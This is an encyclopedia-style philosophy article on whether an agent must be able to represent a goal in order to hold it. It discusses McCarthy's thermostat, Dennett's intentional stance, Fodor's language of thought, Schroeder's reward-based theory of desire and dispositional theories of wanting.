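# Must an agent be able to represent a goal in order to hold it?

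## What it is to hold a goal and to represent it

The representation requirement is the claim, in the philosophy of mind and the theory of artificial intelligence, that an agent can hold a goal only if it can represent what the goal is about. Defenders think that a creature with no way of thinking about paperclips cannot want paperclips. Opponents think that a system can have a goal because of what it does or what it is for, even if nothing inside it represents that goal. The two sides have argued over the same example, the thermostat, for nearly half a century.

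The best-known account of a thermostat's beliefs and goals comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) considers a thermostat that senses the room's temperature, turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and does nothing in between. McCarthy credited it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs or goals to it, not even a belief about whether the heat is on. The philosopher John Searle found this account very funny, and Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the passage in which he professes to admire McCarthy's courage.

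McCarthy admitted that he partly meant to provoke, and that anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning its beliefs. His serious point was that thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and "it believes the room is too cold" describes something that they share and their parts do not. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett objects that although we can say a thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, we can also say that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. The second description covers the same behaviour without mentioning a goal, and a single mechanism explains it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory cues. No single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, so "it wants food" conveys something about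 the animal that its chemistry does not. Bennett's objection works best against an individual thermostat because, as McCarthy pointed out, no single mechanism is common to all possible thermostats.

So what, if anything, does a thermostat want? To answer, one needs some words that ordinary speech runs together.

A *goal* is what an agent is directed at bringing about. It is a *final goal* if the agent wants it for its own sake and not merely as a means to something else. A *desire* is the mental state of wanting something. Philosophers usually call the state of having a goal a desire, but they disagree about whether that state is fundamentally a disposition to act, a tendency to feel pleasure, a judgement that something is good, or something else. A *value* is a lasting final goal, or a standard by which an agent ranks outcomes.

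A *representation* is a state inside a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it, or be fulfilled or unfulfilled. A puddle is evidence of rain but doesn't represent it, because a puddle made by a garden hose isn't an error. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a vending machine that comes closer to representing something. It enters a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a U.S. quarter. Sometimes a worthless slug also puts it into Q, and it is natural to call that a mistake. But if the machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, entering Q becomes correct for a Panamanian coin and a mistake for an American one. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and its owners' intentions determine what counts as an error. Many philosophers conclude that such a machine has only borrowed, or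 "derived", aboutness, and they say the same of a chess computer's goal of beating its opponent.

A *concept* is an element of thought that an agent can reuse in different thoughts about a thing or kind. Someone with the concept of a room can think that the room is cold, that the room needs painting, and that nobody is in the next room. The thermostat has no such element. McCarthy conceded that the structure of the words "the room is too cold" belongs to "our language, not its". The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *True Believers* (1981) that the same control mechanism would regulate water or speed just as well if it were connected to a water tank or a train. He suggested that if the device has any beliefs, they are only that the A is too F or too G, where nothing in the device determines what A, F and G are.

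Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It could also choose its own fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, a state like "the room is too cold" can arise in more ways and have more effects, and the device becomes harder to reuse for anything but heating rooms. Eventually, Dennett thought, only one interpretation of its states remains workable in practice, and by then it has beliefs about heat and about that particular room. On his account, there is no sharp point at which a device's states begin to be about something.

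Much of what Dennett added is a *world-model*, the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what would follow from its actions. An ordinary thermostat has none, as an example from McCarthy's own house illustrates. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered which thermostat had the false belief. Neither did. A stuck valve had prevented the controller from shutting off the hot water. The system did not register the failure because no part of it had predicted what would happen if the shutoff worked.

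### Four things that are easily confused

The dispute is over whether an agent can have a goal without representing what the goal is about, so the definition of a goal should not assume an answer. The definition therefore uses the phrase "directed at" an outcome and leaves open what being directed at an outcome consists in.

An agent that represents what it wants need not also represent *that* it wants it. An owl hunting a vole needs, at most, some way of representing the vole and catching it. It does not need the thought that it is an owl with a desire. McCarthy's thermostat likewise has no beliefs about its own beliefs. People often lack such thoughts too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes someone who wants for months to propose to a partner but spends most of that time thinking about other matters, and it adds that other people are sometimes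 better placed to recognise our attitudes than we are. Harry Frankfurt thought desires about one's own desires matter a great deal because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains, he took them to be what makes a being a person, which requires much more than wanting something. A rat's inability to know that it wants cheese is therefore not by itself a reason to deny that it wants cheese.

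Finally, a thing can be good for an agent that does not want it. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it and hates limes. Sunlight is good for a fern. People also want plenty of things that harm them. This difference between needing and wanting is easy to overlook, partly because we usually guess at desires by starting from needs. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires that a system *ought* to have, given its situation, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The rule predicts behaviour well, but it does not follow that needing something is a way of wanting it.

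### What a desire is about

The *content* of a representation is what it is about. The content of a belief determines what would make the belief true, and the content of a desire determines what would fulfill it. A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when Ann believes that the window is shut and Ben wants it to be shut.

Their states differ in what philosophers call *direction of fit*, an idea they usually trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. The difference lies in whether the state or the world should change when the two do not match. If the window is open, Ann should change her mind, but Ben has made no error, and if anything should change, it is the window. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) say that it would be inappropriate to alter the world to fit a belief, and wrong to drop a desire merely because it is frustrated. A thermostat with a dial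 shows a similar difference. The sensor needs repair if its reading differs from the actual air temperature, while the furnace should come on if the dial's setting is higher than that temperature.

It is unclear how literally to take this metaphor. It relies on the word "should", but furnaces and windows have no duties. Some philosophers keep the normative wording. Others prefer a causal reading, on which the world tends to bring about true beliefs while desires tend to bring about a world that fulfils them. Lauria and Deonna note that the usual interpretation rests on an unstated and disputed assumption that desires are essentially motives for action. Some critics would give up the metaphor altogether. For most purposes, the more modest claim that beliefs are true or false and desires are fulfilled or unfulfilled is enough.

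The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that desires are for states of affairs and not simply for objects. It gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Owning a cup of tea she never drank, or drinking one in ten years, would presumably not satisfy her desire, because she wants to drink some soon. The encyclopedia extends the argument to animals, since an owl's desire for a vole also has conditions of satisfaction, which owning a vole someday would not meet. On the rival view, at least some desires are simply for things. This view is closer to ordinary speech, and it has an obvious appeal for anyone who doubts that owls grasp propositions.

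A state of affairs can also be described in more than one way, and a person can want it under one description but not under another. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. He had left Corinth to avoid doing so. When he married Jocasta he did marry his mother, because marrying is a relation between two people that holds however either of them thinks of the other. But what he wanted depends on how he thought of her, and he thought of her as the queen of Thebes. In the terms used here, "Jocasta" and "Oedipus's mother" have the same *reference*, since they pick out the same woman, but they contribute different contents to a desire.

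The argument that content is more than reference goes back to Gottlob Frege. Suppose a rational person accepts one statement and rejects another that differs only in using a different name for the same thing. If content were only reference, the person would be accepting and rejecting the same content. A page of the Collège de France gives the example of a man who sees someone in a mirror and does not realise that it is himself. He thinks about one person in two ways, which Frege called modes of presentation. Desires for things that do not exist also support this view. Dennett and Haugeland observe that someone can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one. This desire differs from a desire for a unicorn, even though neither object exists to be referred to.

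Some philosophers disagree with Frege. They hold that the content involves only the woman and the marriage, and that the difference lies in a separate "guise" under which Oedipus grasps it. Speaking more loosely, we can also say that Oedipus *did* want to marry his mother, since she is the woman he wanted to marry. But either way, explaining what he did requires mentioning how he thought of her. Similarly, "It wants the room at 68 degrees" describes the thermostat's goal in the speaker's terms, and it takes a further argument to show that those terms are also the thermostat's.

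### Three versions of the requirement

"An agent must represent its goals" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the one before.

- The capacity version: an agent can hold a goal only if it is able to represent the goal's content.
- The explicit version: an agent can hold a goal only if a distinct inner state with that content guides its action.
- The adequacy version: an agent can hold a goal only if such a state guides it and represents the content well enough for the agent to tell fulfilment from failure.

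A woman might keep an arm's length from whoever she is talking to, stepping back when they come closer and forward when they drift away, without ever noticing that she does it. She has the concepts of an arm and a length and could easily form the thought "I am to stand at arm's length", so her case passes the capacity version. But if she moves because she feels uneasy when a face comes too close or a voice grows faint, and no state in her, conscious or unconscious, has arm's length as its content, her case fails the explicit version. That version requires a guiding state with that content, but it doesn't require her to be aware of it.

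A collector who wants a ruby might think of it as a ruby, save for it, and visit dealers because she believes they have rubies. A distinct state with the right content is plainly guiding her. But she cannot tell a ruby from a red spinel, so when a dealer sells her a spinel, she goes home satisfied. Her desire is unfulfilled, and she does not detect this. She passes the explicit version but fails the adequacy version if she must be able to tell fulfilment from failure without help. If she is allowed to ask a gemmologist, she may pass both.

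Whether the thermostat passes depends on how one describes its goal. If someone holds a candle under the sensor on a winter night, the heating will stay off while the room freezes. If the goal is a comfortable room, the device fails even the capacity version, because it cannot represent comfort. But the goal might be only that the sensor should match the dial. The dial's position is a distinct state that guides the switching, and the mechanism reliably distinguishes a match from a mismatch. On this description, a determined defender could claim that the thermostat passes all three versions, provided that the dial's position represents anything in its own right. The vending machine in Panama is a reason to doubt that it does.

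Whether an agent must be able to represent a goal in order to hold it affects which minds are possible. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If some version of the requirement is true, the thesis needs an exception for goals that a mind is too simple to represent. The answer also affects what animals and machines can want. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's view to AI safety, proposes asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, instead of whether it is one. Someone who insists on inner representations has reason to resist that proposal. The answer also bears on what can be done to a being against its wishes, since nobody can act against a wish that a being is unable to have. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, drew that consequence and tied a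 being's rights to its desires. He held that a being's concepts limit what it can desire. An essay in Confluence recounts his example of a newborn kitten, which can want not to be in pain, because it knows pain by feeling it, but cannot want to go on living, because it has no concept of life. The same essay objects that Tooley never satisfactorily says what a concept is.

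## The case that a goal must be represented

Tooley took it for granted that a kitten cannot want something it has no way of thinking about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of wanting would explain why. If Ann believes that the window is shut and Ben wants it to be shut, then according to Fodor each of them has a symbol in the head that means *the window is shut*. Ann's symbol guides her reasoning about how things are, while Ben's, together with his beliefs about windows, leads him to get up and shut the window. Philosophers often say that Ann has the symbol in her "belief box" and Ben has it in his "desire box", where a box is a way of using a symbol, not a place in the brain.

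In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor used the name "representational theory of mind" for the view that beliefs, desires and other "propositional attitudes" (attitudes to something that could be true or false) are relations between an organism and its mental representations. If this view is right, an agent must be able to represent a goal in order to hold it, because a creature with no symbol that means *p* cannot desire that *p*.

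### Fodor's arguments for inner symbols

Jerry Fodor put the symbols in the head because he saw problems with Rudolf Carnap's suggestion that a believer is related to a sentence of a public language, one that he or she is disposed to utter. *Jerry Fodor, "Propositional Attitudes"* (Protevi, 2016), a set of class notes on Fodor's 1978 article, lists several of his objections. Animals have beliefs but no public language. Children seem to need beliefs and desires to learn their first language, so these attitudes cannot come from that language. Fodor therefore kept Carnap's sentences but placed them in an inner "language of thought" that is nobody's native language and that thinkers cannot inspect. This also accounts for Oedipus, who had two inner names for one woman, only one of which occurred in the sentence in his desire box.

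One can set out Fodor's argument from causation, which he developed further in *Psychosemantics* (1987), in four steps:

1. Desires cause actions, and which actions they cause depends on their content. Ben goes to the window because he wants it shut, and he would have stayed in his chair if he had wanted it open.
2. The thing wanted cannot do the causing, because it is not yet there and may never be. People have dug for treasure that nobody buried.
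3. So something already present in the agent must stand in for the thing wanted, and it must differ physically from whatever stands in for the other things the agent could want.
4. So an agent that acts on a desire for p has an inner state that stands for p.

*Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, which presents Fodor's position in order to question it, points out that this argument assumes attitudes have their causal powers because of what they mean. But as Fodor himself insisted, a brain can respond only to a symbol's physical form. His solution was that form corresponds to meaning, as it does in logic. Someone who applies a logician's rules by looking only at the shapes of the formulas will still never get from true premises to a false conclusion.

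The meaning may have nothing left to explain. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the problem with his own arm, which moved to switch on his computer. That movement surely has an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles, and it isn't obvious what his reasons add. Even if Fodor can answer this, Step 3 shows only that *something* in Ben varies with what he wants. It does not show that this something is a separable symbol rather than a difference that runs through his whole brain.

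Fodor's other two arguments would close that gap if they worked. One of them begins with an observation about which desires go together:

1. Anyone who is able to want A to hit B is also able to want B to hit A.
2. The best explanation is that both desires consist of the same parts (one for A, one for B, one for hitting) in a different order.
3. So desires involve representations with reusable parts, as sentences do.

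The first premise concerns what people are able to want. A father who wants to feed the baby doesn't want the baby to feed him, but he understands the idea and could come to want it. Philosophers call this feature of thought *systematicity*. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* presents an argument that derives it from language. Whoever understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it standardly conveys, so whoever can grasp one of these thoughts can grasp the other.

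That derivation does not apply to creatures that do not understand sentences. An owl can want to eat a vole. Perhaps it can also think of the vole eating the owl, but somebody has to show this by studying owls.

The last argument concerns how many things a person can want:

1. There is no end to what a person can want. Someone can want to meet the woman who sold the dog that bit the postman, and so on for as long as anyone's patience lasts.
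2. A finite head cannot hold a separate, unstructured state for each of infinitely many desires.
3. So people must build their desires out of a finite stock of parts.

No one has ever had infinitely many desires, and Fodor was willing, for the sake of argument, to drop that idealisation and rely on systematicity instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents his theory as part of a larger view that thinking is computation over such structures. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against researchers who modelled the mind with networks of simple connected units. *Systematicity redux* presents the argument as a dilemma in which such a network either cannot explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so is no alternative to one.

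These are good arguments about how people represent what they want, but they are much weaker as arguments that every agent must do so. A creature with four goals needs no grammar for combining them. If some simple animal can want food and warmth but cannot form new desires by recombining those it has, the arguments from systematicity and from the endlessness of desire do not apply to it, and an opponent may say that its goals consist in what it does. In Protevi's summary, Fodor conceded that attitudes might conceivably not be relations to inner sentences, and claimed only that his theory worked well and its competitors worked worse.

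### Wanting as a way of learning

Another defence of the requirement appeals to learning rather than to inner sentences. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske proposed that an organism's desires determine which states of affairs will drive a certain kind of learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not develop this into a complete theory of desire. His former student Timothy Schroeder did so in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), arguing that a creature wants p just when its representations of p drive its reward-based learning.

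Reward-based learning occurs when, for example, a pupil speaks up, the teacher smiles, and the pupil then speaks up more often, perhaps without noticing the change. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains this kind of learning partly through an experiment in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys two levers. When a light blinked, pressing the left lever earned a cup of apple juice and pressing the right one earned nothing. What does it take, on Schroeder's theory, for such a monkey to want juice?

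The monkey's senses first produce a state that represents juice. This matters because the brain's reward system never comes into contact with juice. It has only representations to work with, and it has values on record for the kinds of thing they represent. It uses these to keep track of two quantities, the reward the animal is getting now and the reward it can expect shortly. From these it computes a learning signal, which in simplified form is

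signal = reward received now + (reward expected from now on − reward expected a moment ago).

Suppose juice has a value of 10. On an early trial the monkey presses levers more or less at random and expects nothing, so when juice arrives the signal is 10 + (0 − 0) = 10. A positive signal strengthens whatever led up to it, in this case pressing the left lever after the light. It also raises the light's value as a predictor. After many trials the monkey expects juice as soon as the light blinks, so the signal at that moment is 0 + (10 − 0) = 10. When the juice then arrives, the signal is 10 + (0 − 10) = 0, since there is nothing left to learn. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the signal is 0 + (0 − 10) = −10, and the monkey's tendency to press weakens.

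Schultz's recordings fit this pattern. Early in training, the monkeys' dopamine cells (midbrain cells whose bursts of firing seem to carry the learning signal) responded when the juice came. Later they responded to the light instead. Even in the early trials, the cells fired when the monkeys received the juice, not when they drank it. Pober thinks this is because the monkeys had tasted juice before, so receiving it already predicted the taste.

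For Schroeder, the monkey's desire is the standing arrangement by which representations of juice, whenever they occur, contribute to the signal. It is not the signal itself, which lasts only a moment, while a monkey can want juice all day. *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (Neil the Ethical Werewolf, 2005), which attacks Schroeder's definition, quotes it from his book: a desire is "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal". A creature that cannot represent juice therefore cannot want it, because it has nothing to connect to the signal. This is so even if juice regularly makes the creature learn. Two monkeys might learn equally fast from the same cup, one because its brain registers something sweet and the other because its brain registers something wet. They would want different things, because different representations drive their learning.

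So far this follows only from a definition, and we need a reason to accept that definition. Schroeder's reason is that "desire", like "water", names a natural kind whose real nature science can discover. People associate desire with action, pleasure and certain patterns of attention. If one structure in the brain causes all three, desire is whatever that structure does. Schroeder thinks the structure is the dopamine-releasing reward system, and that it produces reward-based learning. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* describes an experiment on whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. When experimenters played rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine cells, the rats' auditory cortex reorganised to pick up that frequency better. It did not reorganise when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there.

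Carolyn Morillo had drawn a different conclusion from the same reward system in 1990. She argued that the release of dopamine is identical to pleasure, and that episodes of pleasure, together with beliefs, originate action. Since desires are what originate action, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. In her favour, the system is active when people feel pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes produces pleasure. But the same would be true if the system were only one of pleasure's normal causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that some pleasant drugs work without the reward system and that rats that have lost theirs still enjoy tastes, which suggests that the system is only a cause.

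There are also cases of reward without apparent pleasure. Tan reports that hospitalised heroin users pressed a lever three thousand times in forty-five minutes for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, but would not do so for saline. Subjects in a separate study rated that dose of morphine worthless. In another experiment, electrical stimulation made rats eat, but without the tongue movements and paw-licking that rats show when they like a food.

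The morphine result is weaker evidence against Morillo's view than it looks, because it shows only that the patients noticed no pleasure. Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain reward signals about sugar and fat. The rats are harder for Morillo to explain, since paw-licking may well be a sign of liking, whether or not the liking is conscious. On balance, the evidence favours Schroeder's view that dopamine release and pleasure are different things.

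The science gives Schroeder less support on what desire is. A reviewer of his *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises his grasp of the science but objects to his move from reward to desire. To reward people, in ordinary speech, is to give them something they desire, whereas experimental psychologists call whatever reinforces behaviour a reward. Schroeder can learn the nature of desire from the theory of reinforcement only if these are the same thing, and the reviewer doubts that they are. The dopamine signal is also more complicated than the arithmetic above suggests. It responds to novelty and uncertainty, and 14 per cent of the midbrain dopamine cells fire at unpleasant stimuli such as pain. Pober adds that some neuroscientists question whether the structures Schroeder names compute reward at all.

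Morillo can accept the representation requirement, however. If pleasure leads to action only together with belief, a creature must still represent juice to act for the sake of it, but the representation is in the belief rather than the desire.

### What the requirement explains

The same move occurs in the most widely held theory of desire, which involves neither dopamine nor inner symbols. Its simplest form, that to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p, is too broad. A woman who walks to work is disposed to wear out her shoes, and a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but neither wants to. The usual remedy is to say that someone who desires p is disposed to do whatever she *believes* will bring about p. The walker has no such disposition, since she wouldn't go looking for gravel if she learned that it wears out shoes faster.

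The remedy separates goals from side effects and tics by bringing in a belief about p. An agent that cannot represent worn-out shoes has no beliefs about how to get them. So philosophers who think desire is entirely a matter of action are often still committed to the capacity version of the requirement. This support is broader than Fodor's or Schroeder's because it does not depend on either's view of the brain.

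An agent can represent an outcome, and act because of that representation, and still not want the outcome. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and his nervousness about this makes him serve that way. His representation of a double fault causes the serve, but he hates the result. On Schroeder's account, he doesn't want to double fault because representing a double fault does not contribute to a reward signal in him, and presumably contributes to a punishment signal.

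Warren Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he finds raises a similar difficulty. The man gets no pleasure from it and, as Lauria and Deonna tell the story, sees no good in it. Most people who discuss him are reluctant to say that he wants the radios on, and Schroeder can agree, provided that a playing radio has no effect on his reward system. But it might have an effect without anything else about him changing, and Pober admits that this is a fair worry. If the man still seems not to want the radios on in that case, the learning theory is wrong about what he lacks.

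Habits pose a problem for anyone who defines desire by its power to motivate, because habits motivate too. A man who moved house last month may drive to his old address out of habit. Nobody would say that he wanted to go there, and arriving does not reward him. It is harder to tell whether an animal is acting from habit or desire, so experimenters have to make the outcome unappealing and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

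Some desires seem to involve no disposition to act. A student who is tired of endless decimals may want pi to be a rational number, and a man in despair may want never to have been born. Defenders of the action theory can reply that these are wishes rather than true desires, or, with David Wall, that the dispositions exist but moderately reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. Schroeder has a simpler explanation. If someone showed the student an apparently sound proof that pi is a ratio of two whole numbers, the thought would contribute to a reward signal, and her desire consists in this. Since neither her behaviour nor any outcome can settle what she wants, little is left to settle it except how she represents pi.

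### How strong a requirement the arguments support

Taken literally, Fodor's theory leads to the explicit version, in which the desire is a distinct symbol that has the right content and guides what the agent does. Schroeder's theory does not lead to this version. In a passage that Pober quotes, Schroeder writes that desires "need not involve actual episodes of representing" their objects. For example, a man under anaesthetic still wants his children to do well. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which is there even in the dark, and the representation to the flick of the switch.

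A trained monkey shows how much the two versions can differ. When the light blinks, its hand goes to the left lever, and by now the learning signal comes with the light. The monkey may be thinking of juice, but Schroeder's definition doesn't require that. Pober also points out that received reward comes too late to motivate the action that earned it, so he identifies desire with *expected* reward. He imagines Homer, who buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, salivates as he unwraps it, and finds it far too sweet. On Pober's theory, Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it. On Schroeder's theory, he had not wanted it since childhood, although Schroeder could add that Homer wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it.

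Pober's revision requires slightly more, since an agent must now be able to represent both the thing wanted and some cue that predicts it, and must have a link between the two. Yet he is not sure that these capacities are part of the desire itself. A desire for p might be like a p-shaped keyhole, in that it is about p because p fits it, not because it contains a representation of p.

Even a desire that is moving someone to act may not involve a thought with the same content. Schiller, in *Acts of Desire*, argues against philosophers who hold that having such a thought means performing a mental act of ascribing a property to a thing. He grants that people often perform such an act when they want something, but says it expresses a desire that is already active. In some cases many different propositions describe what a person wants equally well, and it is implausible that she performs a separate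 mental act for each. Nora's desire for tea, for example, has many conditions. She would protest if the tea came stale or laced with arsenic, but she need not have an inner sentence about arsenic. Aydede's survey of the debate over the language of thought lists attitudes without explicit representations among the standard objections to it. The usual illustration is Dennett's chess program, which gets its queen out early although nothing in it explicitly represents that aim.

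If some desires are for things rather than states of affairs, then a desire need not be a relation to a proposition. This would count against Fodor's inner sentences but not against the capacity version, since an owl that simply wants a vole must still be able to represent voles.

It is unclear how little can count as representing a goal. Schroeder holds that the desire for food is not intrinsic, because it comes and goes with appetite. He thinks it serves unconscious desires to keep blood sugar, salt and the like near certain levels, and he locates those desires in the parts of the hypothalamus that monitor the levels. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants to eat the roll. Also, something that monitors salt and keeps it near a set level is much like a thermostat with a dial. If it represents its goal, the requirement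 that goals be represented excludes much less than its defenders usually suppose, and the thermostat lacks only the connection to learning.

The oddest consequence of the learning theory is that a creature could have desires even if it was by nature unable to move or feel. Galen Strawson had already imagined beings who cannot act but are delighted by sunshine and dismayed by storms, and many people will grant that these beings want it to be sunny. Schroeder has to grant the same of a creature that doesn't even enjoy the sun, as long as its representations of sunny days drive the right kind of learning. Tan accepts this and concludes that some machine-learning programs can plausibly have desires. Others will think that the theory is no longer about desire. Schroeder can answer that people were once wrong about the nature of water too, but this persuades only people who already think desire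 is a natural kind.

Such a creature may have desires, but it is hard to see how it could have goals, because it is not directed at bringing anything about. The same is true of the student and pi. Carruthers argues that many philosophers conflate felt desires with goal states, which are quite distinct. If he is right, the cases that seem most clearly to require representation are cases of desire without a goal. Someone could then accept all of Schroeder's theory and still hold that a system can have a goal it does not represent.

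## The case that behaviour or function is enough

If a system can have a goal that nothing inside it represents, then something other than representation must make that goal the system's own. Most philosophers who believe in such goals have tried to explain them by the system's behaviour, or by what evolution or a designer made the system for.

### Dispositions to act

Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get," but people want many things that they are not trying to get. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango, but there are none in the house and she is unwilling to go shopping. She is still disposed to get one, and would if it were more convenient. The usual definition, which Michael Smith defends, therefore defines desire only as a disposition to do what one believes will work. On this view, Janet's desire is the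 fact that she would go to the fridge if she thought there was a mango in it, or ask a friend if she thought the friend had one, not an item in her head that means *mango*.

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker tried to define both desire and belief as dispositions to act, without mentioning symbols. To desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about p if one's beliefs were true. The mention of beliefs seems to bring representation back in, but Stalnaker defined belief in the same way. Someone believes p if the actions he is disposed to take would generally get him what he wants, supposing that p and his other beliefs are true.

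This removes Fodor's inner sentences but not all representation, since Janet's beliefs can still be true or false. Defining belief and desire in terms of each other also creates a difficulty. If a man walks out into the rain without an umbrella, we can explain this by saying that he wants to stay dry and believes it isn't raining, or that he wants to get wet and believes it is. Stalnaker thought dispositions alone leave too much open, so he added that beliefs are states that, under normal conditions, depend on the facts they are about. That addition makes what goes on inside the man relevant again.

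Stampe uses a tennis player, whose fear of a double fault makes him serve one, to argue that even the definition with beliefs in it is too broad. The example is less damaging than it looks, because the definition says that someone who wants a double fault is disposed to do *whatever* he believes will bring one about. The player may be disposed to serve in a certain way when he is nervous, but he would not step over the line on purpose or ask the umpire to call the ball out. Donald Davidson's climber is harder to deal with. He wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. He has the desire, and it causes the movement that would satisfy it, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Explaining what went wrong requires some account of how the desire produced the movement, which the definition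 doesn't include.

John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon raise a different objection, that people also act on judgements about what is good or obligatory. A man may visit his aunt because he thinks he ought to, without wanting to at all. This is a problem for a theory of desire, but it matters less for a theory of goals, because visiting his aunt is his goal whether he acts from desire or duty.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon describe a harder case in *Connectionism and Eliminativism*. Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do either at her office, so she goes there. On the common-sense view, she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though her desire to send e-mail would have been enough by itself. But she has both dispositions whichever desire moved her. If desires are only dispositions, it is hard to see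 what could make it true that she went for one reason and not the other.

Ramsey and colleagues think the example shows that we ordinarily think of desires as separate inner states, some of which can be active while others are idle, but they doubt that this view is right. They trained a small network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge whether each of sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", was true. The trained network answered correctly, but it had no separate part that encoded any one proposition. They argue that if human memory works like this, then nothing in us fits the common-sense notion of a belief. Someone who thinks of beliefs and desires as dispositions can conclude instead that we do have them, but that the common-sense view of how we store them is wrong. That person would then have to accept that there is often no fact about which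 of Alice's desires made her go to the office.

### The chess program and its queen

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires, whatever its internal structure, if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by adopting what he calls the *intentional stance*. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

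Dennett's example of the chess program comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?", a 1977 review of Fodor's work. The designer of a chess program had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This aim appeared nowhere in the rival program's code, but knowing about it was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board.

Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000) reports Robert Cummins's suggestion about how a chess program might come to bring its queen out early. The program prefers to move its less valuable pieces, and it also prefers aggressive moves. Early in the game the less valuable pieces can seldom do anything aggressive, so the program often moves a more valuable one. It needs no rule about the queen or about what to do early in the game.

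Part of Fodor's reply in *Psychosemantics* rests on the difference between a program's rules and the data to which it applies them. A calculator follows the laws of arithmetic without containing a statement of them, and any computer must have some of its rules built in. Fodor therefore required a thinker to represent the things it reasons about, such as the positions of the chess pieces, but not every rule it follows. His slogan, which Chandler quotes, was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". If a desire is an episode in the program's reasoning and affects what the program does, its content must be written down somewhere. The supposed desire for an early queen is a description of how the program's reasoning tends to turn out, rather than an episode in it.

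Fodor also admitted that people use words like "wants" more widely than this. He compared the word "water", which people once applied to many liquids that turned out to be something else, or to be water mixed with a lot of other things. H2O explains why water quenches thirst, and the word's use for other liquids is derivative. He thought inner representations likewise explain why talk of beliefs and desires works so well, and that such talk explains nothing without them. He added that if following a law were enough for knowing it, planets would know Kepler's laws.

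Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, agrees that we cannot do without talk of beliefs and desires in daily life, and says he has "tirelessly sung the praises" of what the intentional stance can do. But he denies that the usefulness of such talk shows that beliefs and desires are definite inner states with causes and effects. The only argument he finds for this in Fodor's opening chapter is that we don't know how to give up such talk and so had better try to keep it. Dennett thinks this is sensible as a research strategy, since biologists learned a great deal by treating each of Mendel's genes as a distinct item spelled out in DNA, even though molecular biology may show that, strictly speaking, there are no such genes.

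He is right that useful predictions don't prove that inner states exist, but by the same reasoning they don't prove that the chess program has a goal. One way to test whether it wants its queen out is to see what it does when something is in the way. A player who wanted her queen out would move a pawn *in order to* clear a path for it. If Cummins's suggestion is correct, the program wouldn't do this. It would make whichever move scored best, and if a knight had an aggressive move available, the queen might stay on its starting square all game. This makes the early queen look like the walker's worn-out shoes, a predictable result of what the program does rather than one of its aims.

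Chandler disagrees. He thinks the program has a "tacit desire" to get its queen out early, because its designers built it to do so. This seems unlikely, because the remark was a criticism. Beginners learn not to bring the queen out early because the opponent can then chase it, and the program's designers probably regarded the habit as a bug. Dennett's own rule is that we should attribute the desires a system ought to have, and it is not obvious that the program ought to have this one.

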